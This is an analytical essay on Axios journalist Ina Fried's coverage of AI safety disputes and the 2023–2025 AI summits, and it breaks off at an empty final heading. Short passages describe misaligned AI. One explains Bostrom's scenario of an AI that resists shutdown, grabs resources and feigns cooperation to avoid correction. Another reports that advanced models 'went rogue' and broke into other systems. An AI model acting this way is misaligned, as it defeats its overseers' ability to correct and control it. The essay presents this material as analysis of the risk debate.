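# Ina Fried's reporting on AI safety debates and international AI summits

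## Ina Fried's work at Axios and the AI warnings and summit of 2023

Ina Fried is an American technology journalist and the chief technology correspondent of Axios, a news site in Arlington, Virginia. She covered Microsoft for CNET from 2000 to 2010, then mobile technology for All Things Digital, and in 2014 joined Re/code, the technology and business site that Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg launched. She has worked at Axios since 2017, first writing the daily technology newsletter Login and then its successor, AI+, which covers artificial intelligence.

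Her staff page, Axios' *Ina Fried*, lists stories up to March 2026 and calls her the author of the AI+ newsletter, though "co-author" is more accurate. Masters of Scale's *We read the AI fine print, so you don’t have to*, the page for a podcast interview with her, calls her a co-author and says she hosts the AI+ Summits, a series of live events that Axios runs. Each issue of the newsletter opens with a greeting from one reporter ("Ina here", or "Hi, it's Ryan"), but many of the items below it name somebody else, so a greeting from Fried shows that she fronted the issue that day but not that she reported the items in it.

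Fried has covered debates over what AI safety means. Broadly, the term means preventing harm from AI, but people disagree about which harms it should include. Some give priority to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Others start from harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, fraud and disinformation. In 2023 this disagreement reached heads of government. Scientists and company chiefs warned of extinction in May, the White House collected safety pledges in July, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. No article on any of these events under Fried's own name has been found. Ryan Heath, who then wrote the newsletter with her, did most of the Axios coverage.

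### The Axios format

Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz founded Axios in 2016 on the idea that news should be quick to read. Most articles run to fewer than 300 words. The house style, "Smart Brevity", breaks a story into bullet points under stock labels: "Why it matters" introduces the significance, "Yes, but" an objection, "Between the lines" an interpretation, and "thought bubble" the writer's own view. A typical issue of AI+ in 2023 ran 1,100 to 1,300 words. It opened with one longer item and a few shorter ones, followed by "Training data", a list of one-sentence summaries, many with links to other outlets, and ended with a light-hearted item called "+ This".

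This style works well for claims a reporter can check, such as whether a pledge has a deadline, and "Yes, but" gives objections a regular place. It works less well for arguments with several steps, because each step needs its own defence and a bullet point is too short for one. The case for existential risk is such an argument. It depends on developers building systems more capable than people, on those systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and on people failing to stop them.

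The issue that Fried opened on 1 November 2023, the first day of the British summit, shows the difficulty. In two consecutive sentences, Axios (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, thought big technology companies were exaggerating the extinction danger to get the regulation they favoured, and that the head of Google DeepMind rejected the charge of fear-mongering. The item shows that the two men disagree about motives, but it does not address whether the danger is real, which is a separate question because a company can profit from a true warning.

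Axios also has a financial tie to OpenAI, a company it covers. The site discloses in its AI coverage that OpenAI may use part of Axios's story archive under a licensing and technology agreement. In return, OpenAI helps pay for Axios's launch in four cities and provides some AI tools. The agreement came after the events of 2023, since in July of that year Axios was still describing a deal between OpenAI and the Associated Press as one of the first of its kind. Readers may want to consider the agreement when reading Fried's later reporting on OpenAI.

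### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The statement didn't include a mechanism, probability or policy, which probably made it easier for people with quite different views to sign.

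In that morning's newsletter from Axios (2023), Heath gave the statement one bullet point in a piece headlined "Zero chance for global AI regulation". He argued that governments would probably need a catastrophe before they wrote international rules for AI. He pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency opened 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took another 13 years to come into effect. He also mentioned a faster case, the Montreal Protocol of the 1980s, whose negotiators needed four years to ban around 100 chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That example arguably weakens the headline's claim more than Heath allowed, because governments acted on scientific evidence of a growing danger without first experiencing a catastrophe like Hiroshima.

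Heath also described cyberattacks, scams, disinformation, surveillance and bias as "less science-fictional but more likely" than a runaway superintelligence. He gave no source for the ranking. It may well be right, but it does not directly answer the statement, since a signer could think extinction unlikely and still rank it with nuclear war because of what would be lost. Heath's point about the conduct of the executives calling for rules was better supported. Altman had just raised the possibility of leaving the European market over "over-regulation" and then backed down, and Google was withholding its Bard chatbot from the EU and Canada without saying why.

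### A new newsletter and the White House pledges

Six weeks later, on 14 July 2023, Fried described her own approach in a signed reflection in the last issue of Login before it became AI+ (Axios, 2023). She wrote that covering technology meant tempering enthusiasm with "an awareness of its pitfalls". The pitfalls she named were that technology can isolate people as well as connect them and that it can automate human biases. Both are present harms, and she did not mention extinction.

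She also revisited old predictions. When she interviewed Bill Gates for the first issue of Login in 2017, he was excited about AI and worried that the United States was not ready for a pandemic, and she later judged him prescient on both counts. He also promoted virtual and augmented reality, which in her view had yet to live up to the hype. She admitted that Login had "spilled a lot of ink" over 5G networks.

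One week later seven companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments, meaning public safety pledges that no law enforces. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. America's Newspapers' *Biden gets AI firms to take pledge* credits the Axios report to Heath and Ashley Gold. As they described it in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), the companies promised to:

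- let outside experts examine their products;
- share information about risks with one another and with the government;
- guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and on which a model runs;
- develop watermarks or similar marks for material that AI has made.

A frontier model is usually one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but the pledges defined the models they covered as "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Read literally, the pledges applied to the next generation of models and left out the chatbots that people were already using.

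Heath and Gold were sceptical. They found no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether a company had kept its word, and the White House could not say when companies would report on their progress or when outsiders would check it. The commitments did not cover privacy, the sources of training data, payment for copyrighted work or jobs. Heath and Gold added that the pledges could become an excuse to go slowly on stricter bills in Congress. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told them that after the experience with social media he expected "a lot of lip service". The administration said more would follow. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, promised "waves of action", and in that day's Axios AM, a sister newsletter, Axios (2023) quoted the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, on the need for new legislation.

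On 25 July, Fried's colleague Scott Rosenberg, an editor of the AI+ newsletter, argued there that the most important question about AI was how its makers intended to profit, not whether it would destroy humanity (Axios, 2023). He wrote that companies' pledges of responsibility would last only as long as their investors' cash. He acknowledged that OpenAI capped its investors' returns and that Anthropic's legal structure let it weigh other goals against profit, but he thought determined leaders could undo either.

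Fried opened the next day's issue. The lead item, which carries no other writer's name, was about Amazon's plans for its voice assistant, Alexa. Axios (2023) noted that because generative AI is known to make things up, Amazon had to be sure that a chatty Alexa would not open doors or start cars when it shouldn't. In the second item, Heath reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were setting up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most powerful models, and repeated the complaint that the July pledges lacked concrete targets.

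### The Bletchley Park summit

The United States introduced binding AI rules just before the summit. In the issue that Fried opened on 30 October 2023, Maria Curi and Gold reported that an executive order from President Biden would require developers of the most powerful systems to notify the government and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. These requirements went beyond the July pledges (Axios, 2023). Two days later, Heath reported that the order covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that experts said excluded nearly every service then available, and that it was unclear what the government could do about a bad result.

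The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main product was a non-binding declaration. All 28 states present signed it, including the United States and China, according to CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University. The EU also signed. The governments acknowledged the dangers of frontier AI, although the text begins with existing uses and harms, as Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) observed. In the days before the summit, the British government had announced £100 million for AI in health and the life sciences and £118 million for AI skills, according to the same digest. Economic promise was therefore already part of the 2023 summit, before it became the dominant theme at the Paris summit in 2025.

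On the second day, the countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, according to the chair's statement from the UK government (2023). AI companies were also to give governments early access to their systems, but Perrigo (2023) wrote in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that the details were light and called the progress "limited, but meaningful".

The more durable result was the AI safety institute, a new kind of public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain, the United States and Singapore each announced one around the time of the summit, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The United States put its institute in the Commerce Department, Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reported. The participants also agreed to meet again in six months, which led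 to the Seoul summit and another round of company pledges.

Vice President Harris disputed the summit's emphasis in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November. She argued that safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risks, including bias, discrimination and disinformation, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*. Her examples, according to Eastern Eye, were elderly people whom a faulty algorithm denies healthcare and women whose abusive partners threaten them with explicit fake photographs. If people cannot tell fact from fiction, she asked, "is that not existential for democracy?"

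Harris was adding to the agenda, since the White House (2023) press briefing included "potentially catastrophic risks" on the same spectrum. But in her question, she used "existential" to refer to the survival of a political system rather than the survival of humanity. The two problems also call for different remedies. Tests before release may catch a dangerous capability in a handful of frontier models, but they will do little for a patient whose insurer relies on a bad algorithm and who needs a regulator or a court.

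Axios gave the summit little space. Heath's lead on 1 November mentioned it as the place where Harris would have to begin a dialogue with China. On 2 November the declaration got one sentence, far below a long piece on labels for AI-made content, and Axios (2023) wrongly dated the signing to Tuesday instead of Wednesday. On 6 November the summit appeared only in a subordinate clause of an item about Elon Musk's new chatbot, Grok. Axios (2023) said Grok would be subject to "testing requirements" agreed at the summit, which overstated voluntary arrangements with few details. Fried added a thought bubble to that item on a different point, suggesting that customers might start to choose chatbots by the politics of their answers.

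She was busy that week with Axios's first AI+ Summit, held in San Francisco on 8 November. Her issue that morning led with a report by Heath and Margaret Talev on a survey of 216 computer science professors at leading American universities. Axios had run the survey with the research firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University. Axios (2023) reported that 56% of the professors thought AI executives were disingenuous in calling for regulation, although 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up. Asked to choose one priority for regulation, 34% picked misinformation and 20% national security.

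Fried interviewed Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, and the filmmaker Justine Bateman, who advised the Hollywood actors' union, on stage. According to Rosenberg's account for Axios (2023), Al-Dahle described new image tools for Instagram and said that Meta's researchers had spent 80% of their time on "alignment", the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Rosenberg does not explain how Meta arrived at that figure. Bateman wanted no generative AI in entertainment and attributed the industry's interest in it to greed. The same issue carried Fried's report on the programming assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told her that developers who used the assistant were happier, and under "Yes, but" she wrote about the new skills they would need.

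## The Seoul pledges and the dispute over what AI safety means, 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second, smaller summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with leaders meeting online and digital ministers in Seoul, and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats the addition of innovation as an early sign of the turn away from safety at Paris. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, saw some merit in the complaint that the new topics diluted what had set Bletchley Park apart. They still thought the meeting worthwhile, partly because Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own AI safety institutes, and ten countries and the EU had agreed that such institutes would work together as a network.

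### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first seven signers of the White House pledges in 2023 were all American, but the Seoul group also included Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company would assess its models before release and, where appropriate, during training, and monitor how close they came to a threshold. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

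The Seoul pledges were stronger on paper than the 2023 White House pledges. They had a deadline and a condition for stopping, and they covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, while the White House pledges covered only the next generation.

The companies still made most of the decisions, however. Each would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it published its reasons. It could withhold commercially sensitive information when the harm from disclosure was out of proportion to the benefit to society. It also had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing its risks, but could meet that requirement by saying that they took no part. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

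Critics objected to this at once. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, quoted Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, who had seen no "mention of consequences". Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought companies should not decide for themselves what was dangerous, and called for regulation. There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. According to a late-April Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four developers that had promised at Bletchley to give the British institute early access had yet to do so.

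According to Jackson, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including models that could evade human oversight or help someone obtain biological or chemical weapons. China took part in the summit but did not sign this statement. The governments planned to discuss their proposals at the Paris summit, which did little to follow up on the companies' pledges.

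No known article by Fried covers the Seoul summit. The 24 May issue of Axios' *AI+* (2024), published two days after the summit ended, led with mistakes in Google's new AI-written search summaries. The newsletter gave much more attention that month to OpenAI than to the summit.

### The resignations at OpenAI

On 17 May, four days before the release of the Seoul commitments, which OpenAI signed, Jan Leike publicly explained why he had resigned from the company. He had led its "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left the same week. The team studied how people could keep control of future systems more capable than themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate team for this work. The company said it had begun to fold the work into its other research teams some weeks earlier.

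Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted posts in which Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models. The shortage of computing power also raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken its 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem his team was working on. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over "core priorities" for quite some time, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*.

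Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote that they would delay releasing a model if it had not met their safety bar. In its coverage of the team's closure, Axios reported that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams. The companies said that safety work does more good inside the product and research teams, while critics said that only a dedicated team can secure resources and a voice in decisions. Leike's account doesn't fit either view neatly, since he led a dedicated team alongside a co-founder and still ran short of computing power.

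It is hard to tell how many colleagues agreed with Leike, because former employees had signed restrictive non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI did not release them from these until that month. Altman also apologised for exit terms that let the company take back departing employees' equity. Later evidence supports Leike's account. According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker argued, in an investigation based partly on memos Sutskever had compiled, that OpenAI abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew.

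Fried opened two issues of AI+ that dealt with these events. "Doomers have lost the AI fight", the lead item of 16 May in Axios' *AI+* (2024), divided people into "doomers" who feared extinction, ethicists who feared bias and deception, and accelerationists who thought it would be a crime to slow AI down. It said that the accelerationists had taken over the industry. The 29 May issue, Axios' *AI+* (2024), came a day after OpenAI announced a new safety committee and the start of training on its next large model. Its lead item compared Altman to Mark Zuckerberg, who had apologised for Facebook's missteps for years while pressing ahead. The next item reported that Leike was joining Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

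None of these items has a byline, and only a note in the second issue is clearly Fried's own. In it, she wrote that she would interview Helen Toner on stage at Axios's AI+ Summit in New York the following week. Toner was on the OpenAI board that tried to remove Altman in November 2023.

### "AI safety's partisan battlefield"

The resignations also prompted the lead item of 3 June in Axios' *AI+* (2024), "AI safety's partisan battlefield". Its author is unknown, and the separate web version, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), has no byline either. The newsletter's unsigned greeting is from someone on the way to the New York summit, which fits Fried but doesn't settle who wrote the item. Scott Rosenberg, one of the issue's two editors, is another possibility. In *Glaze builds an archive*, Rosenberg (2026) describes himself as largely a sceptic about generative AI, which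 matches the item's tone but would also match many other journalists.

The writer's main point is that everyone claims to support AI safety but people mean different things by it. The item starts with four of these meanings, roughly in order of how many people would agree:

- AI should not plot to wipe out humankind.
- It should not spread harmful information or misinformation.
- It should not discriminate by skin color or gender.
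- It should give a factual record of history and current events.

"Harmful information" covers two different problems here, which the writer illustrates with accurate instructions for making a bioweapon and inaccurate labels for toxic mushrooms. A developer can fix the labels by making the model more truthful, but that wouldn't fix the bioweapon instructions, which are dangerous because they are accurate.

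The writer then traces the phrase "AI safety" to researchers who began using it about a decade earlier, out of concern about existential risk. Later, as police, lenders and employers adopted AI, ethicists and social researchers warned that biased programs could deny people a loan, a job or their freedom. ChatGPT brought another problem in 2022, because its developer had trained it on an internet full of lies and abuse. Retraining such models to ground them in fact would have taken many months and a lot of money, so companies added "guardrails", partial fixes that made false or offensive answers less common. These could overcorrect, so a developer who wanted an image generator to stop drawing only white professionals might end up with an all-Black portrait of America's founding fathers. Many on the right took such results as proof that the big companies' AI was "woke".

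"AI safety" began as a research term and ended up in a culture war. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot as its running example. One of the problems it covered was how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase to finish faster. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a broad definition that includes any work meant to prevent harm from AI, including bias and misinformation. By February 2025 Britain and the United States had moved toward a narrower view, treating safety mainly as a security matter, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025).

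### The early doomsday scenarios

The writer calls the first researchers' scenarios "vague and far-fetched" and mentions an AI that destroys civilization to "maximize paper clip output". The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it to illustrate his argument that a machine could be extremely capable and still have a trivial goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the machine off and if it controls more resources, so the machine would have a reason to resist its makers and to take things that people need to live. While it was still weak, it would also have a reason to seem cooperative, so that nobody corrected it. The writer mentions the deception and the destruction but leaves out the reasoning that connects them, and without it the story sounds absurd.

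"Vague" is the fairer of the two words. Bostrom doesn't specify when such a machine will exist or how anyone would build it, and critics can reasonably ask whether real systems would pursue one goal so single-mindedly. The newsletter didn't give enough support for "far-fetched". One reason it gave, on 16 May, was that doomsday looked less likely as the public got used to the limits of current AI tools. But Leike was worried about later models, and the failings of a chatbot in 2024 are little evidence of how those will behave.

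The web version of the June item includes a better objection from Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist. He thought it made no sense to work urgently on controlling systems much smarter than people before anyone had "the beginning of a hint" of a design for one smarter than a house cat. Leike thought the problems were "quite hard to get right" and that OpenAI was not on course to solve them. The two men disagreed about how much time would pass between the first clear signs of a system much smarter than people and its arrival, and waiting for a design is a mistake if that time is short.

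The term "far-fetched" also understates how seriously the worry was taken in 2024. Less than two weeks before the item appeared, the governments at Seoul had listed a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible severe risk. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (August 2026) later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their advanced models "went rogue" and broke into other systems. These incidents fell far short of extinction, but they meant that loss of control was no longer only hypothetical.

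### Elon Musk and "woke" AI

According to the June item, Musk led an effort to "rebrand" AI safety as the removal of guardrails against antisemitism, racism and other offences. He and his allies regarded those guardrails as censorship. Musk had said at a Milken Institute event in May that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is politically incorrect. The writer conceded that people who fear censorship more than hate speech can call this a form of safety, but added that Musk had limited the speech of X users who criticised him. In a "thought bubble", the writer also doubted that AI could settle what is true for a public that disagrees about the inflation rate and the result of the 2020 election.

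Even if it could, truthfulness would help with the mushroom labels but not with the bioweapon instructions. Musk's own product also fell short of the principle. When Goldman (2024) tried the image generator in xAI's chatbot, Grok, that August, she got pictures of two events that had never happened, Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Donald Trump. She couldn't get a picture of Kamala Harris in handcuffs, so Grok did have some guardrails.

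The item leaves out Musk's other view of AI safety. He had publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 (Fortune, 2025), and xAI had just signed the Seoul commitments. In August 2024 he supported California's AI safety bill, citing the risk to the public (Hetzner, 2024). It is therefore more accurate to say that Musk added a meaning to "AI safety" than that he replaced the old one. However, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, although the Seoul text committed it to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly.

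### Does "partisan" explain the resignations?

The word fits the argument over guardrails, which did set left against right, but it doesn't explain why Leike left OpenAI. The reasons he published were about computing power, priorities and the pull of new products, not political parties or "woke" chatbots. Altman and Brockman said they wanted more safety work too. Two weeks earlier, Axios had described the dispute as one over OpenAI's "strategy of speed", which is closer to what Leike wrote. The June writer said only that the resignations had "reignited" an old debate in Silicon Valley, not that party politics caused them. But under that headline, a reader could easily take them for part of the fight between left and right.

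Party was also a poor predictor of views on AI in Congress in 2024. That year House leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. When a NOTUS reporter later tried to record every member's view of AI, the results were "strikingly partisan", so the newsletter may have been right but early. But Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described alliances across party lines and splits within the parties ahead of the midterm elections. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul and a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, had worked together on the first statewide moratorium on data centers while still disagreeing on other AI policy.

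## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. The organisers replaced "safety" in the title with "action" and invited far more people. Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 people from 30 countries at the Bletchley Park summit.

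Fried covered the summit and also interviewed a chief executive on stage there on Monday, 10 February. In the next day's issue of Axios' AI+, the writer mentioned spending Monday "moderating at the AI Action Summit all day", so the writer is almost certainly Fried. Axios published its main report, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, on 12 February without a byline. Fried probably wrote at least part of it, since she took the photograph and conducted the stage interview.

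### The report of 12 February

Axios opened its article by reporting that, over three days, the consistent message inside the Grand Palais, the summit's main venue, was that AI's opportunities were now "way greater than the threats". Axios attributed this view to the people in the hall and did not endorse it. The summit was supposed to tackle dangers such as job losses and climate impacts, but unlike the two earlier summits, it mostly celebrated AI's benefits.

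Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the biggest risk "could be missing out". He argued that every generation fears new technology will make the next generation's lives worse, and that the opposite almost always happens. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told Fried on stage that Europe and the world needed to adopt AI faster. Both men run companies that sell AI, and Axios acknowledged that optimism from executives was unsurprising.

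Pichai's argument works best for harms that a society can notice and correct. It doesn't address the concern of those who signed the 2023 extinction statement, because humanity's survival of past technologies is poor evidence about one that it might not survive. He could still be right that delay does great harm, for instance by making medicines arrive late, but he would then have to weigh that harm against the danger of extinction.

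Axios also reported that political leaders mostly spoke optimistically, but gave less evidence for this. President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's nuclear and clean energy to data centre builders with the line "Plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's "Drill, baby, drill". OpenAI executives said that in private meetings, government leaders had been more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. Sam Altman said the summit had a "very different energy" from those in Bletchley and Seoul.

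OpenAI had a stake in the account it gave, because it was the intended beneficiary of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Stargate also gave governments an obvious reason to talk to OpenAI about data centres. Axios quoted no official who confirmed the account. The business day at Station F, a start-up incubator, is also weak evidence of what governments wanted, because the organisers had planned it for business. Axios compared the day to TechCrunch Disrupt, a start-up conference.

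The dissenters appear in the second half of the article. Under "Yes, but", Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, warned that AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, was more hopeful than critical. She was confident that important conversations about safety were taking place, even if the official results brought no tangible progress. Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appear last, under "The other side". Bengio wrote on X that the science called for leaders to take AI's major risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Amodei asked for "greater focus and urgency".

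More than half of the report's roughly 650 words describe the optimism. Hoffman and Finlay get about 90 to 100 words each, and Bengio and Amodei share about 90. A reader who stopped after "Yes, but" would think the main objection to the summit was about jobs.

Axios also quoted one of the milder passages from Amodei's statement, which mentioned "the risks of AI" without specifying them. In the full text from Anthropic, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wrote that AI systems could amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The risks he named included help with biological or nuclear weapons and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans.

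Still, the first item on Amodei's list was that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, so he shared some of the summit's competitive outlook. He was blunter later on the Hard Fork podcast, where he predicted that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference would "look like fools" (transcribed in Reece, 2025).

### What Fried's access gave the report

Attending the summit let Fried get first-hand remarks from Mensch, Altman and Finlay, and a feel for the event that she could not have got from a transcript. It may also have skewed her choice of sources. The optimists spoke to Axios or from the stage, while Hoffman was quoted from prepared remarks, Bengio from a social media post and Amodei from a press statement. Yet Bengio was in Paris, and Caroli found him "omnipresent" at the side events, where many of the discussions about losing control of AI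 took place. Fried could not have attended those events on Monday because she was moderating at the Grand Palais all day.

There is no sign that moderating itself softened Fried's coverage. She told newsletter readers that she had moderated, but the 12 February report mentions only the interview with Mensch.

Kahn (2025), also reporting from Paris, gave the critics more space in his Fortune article *The Paris AI Action Summit was a fork in the road*. He too described the festive mood, including a late-night dance party at the Foreign Ministry, but contrasted it with AI executives' predictions that human-level AI might be two to five years away. He quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, calling the declaration's lack of safety measures "a recipe for disaster". Kahn also reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had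 dismissed existential risk as "science fiction" in her opening address. Her remark is better evidence for the Axios thesis than Macron's joke about energy, because it shows the host government rejecting the concern outright.

Kahn also covered the argument about jobs in more detail. On a panel, Hoffman and Gilbert Houngbo of the International Labour Organization said that workers wanted a say in how employers use AI and did not want to block it. Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus, answered that unions and employers negotiate contracts only every few years, while managers could barely see a few months ahead. This is a reason not to write AI plans into long contracts, but employers could consult workers more often in other ways.

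### Vance's speech and the money

The strongest support for the thesis was Vice President JD Vance's speech, which Axios covered in one sentence. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance began by saying that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, opposed ideological bias in AI and said that the technology would make workers more productive and never replace them. The Spectator's *Read* also quotes him as saying that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

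Vance did acknowledge some dangers in his speech. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop hostile states from acquiring capabilities that threatened "all of our people". Near the end, he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". His four main points did not include the possibility that developers might lose control of their own systems.

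European leaders also backed their optimism with money. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a €200 billion plan, of which companies had pledged €150 billion. Macron also promised to "simplify" European regulation, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The Axios report mentioned neither the spending plans nor the promise to loosen rules, though both are firmer evidence of a change in policy than the atmosphere at Station F.

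### What changed in the declarations

The official texts changed less simply than the speeches. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and its signers endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The Paris text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, differs in the list of dangers that governments were willing to name.

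| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" possible from the most capable models | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "issues of control" among the substantial risks | Not mentioned |
| Biotechnology and cybersecurity | Areas of special concern | Not mentioned |
| Other concerns | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Inequality, jobs, energy use, information integrity |
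| Companies | "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of frontier models | A note of the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |
| Next steps | Research on frontier safety and another summit in 2024 | A public-interest AI platform and observatories for jobs and energy |

The Paris declaration still mentioned safety but left out the catastrophic risks that had prompted the first summit. Its signers called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", wrote that its benefits depended on "Trust and Safety" and commended the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Some reporters and analysts overstated the change. Kahn wrote that safety made no appearance in the declaration, and Caroli thought the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

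Axios wrote only that critics found the Paris declaration short on specifics and enforceability. The criticism was fair, but the Bletchley declaration was not enforceable either. A bigger difference between the two was that the Paris declaration left out Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm. That omission would have supported the headline better than most of the quotes did.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

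China, India and the EU signed the declaration. The Canadian copy of the text lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counted 61 signatories. Axios covered the American and British refusals to sign in the same half-sentence, although the two governments seem to have had quite different reasons.

The United States gave no immediate explanation, Reuters reported. Caroli wrote that the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. Taken at face value, the British objection was that the declaration did too little about danger, which doesn't fit an account of enthusiasm replacing fear.

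It is uncertain how far to believe Britain's stated reason. Kahn thought that Britain wanted to avoid antagonising the Trump administration. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, thought Britain might be willing to defend what it had started at Bletchley. Both motives could have played a part. None of the three cited a British official for their reading, so the stated reason remains the best evidence.

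### The Seoul deadline

Axios did not mention that the Seoul deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell that week. Many companies had met it, according to Caroli, but none presented its framework at the event, and they used the stage to promote their products instead. Campos and Touzet blamed the organisers, who had left the companies' follow-up out of the programme.

Axios could have checked this claim in a few bullet points by listing which companies had published a framework and which had not. Leaving that out made the summit look like a bigger change of mood than it was, since the companies had continued some of their safety work while saying little about it on stage.

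The coverage also omits the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that Bengio coordinated with about 100 experts and that came out shortly before the summit. Axios quoted his complaint that leaders were ignoring the science but did not mention that he had just published a summary of it. Campos and Touzet thought the French had sidelined the report. They also described banners in the main hall that read "Science, not Science Fiction".

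### Setback or correction?

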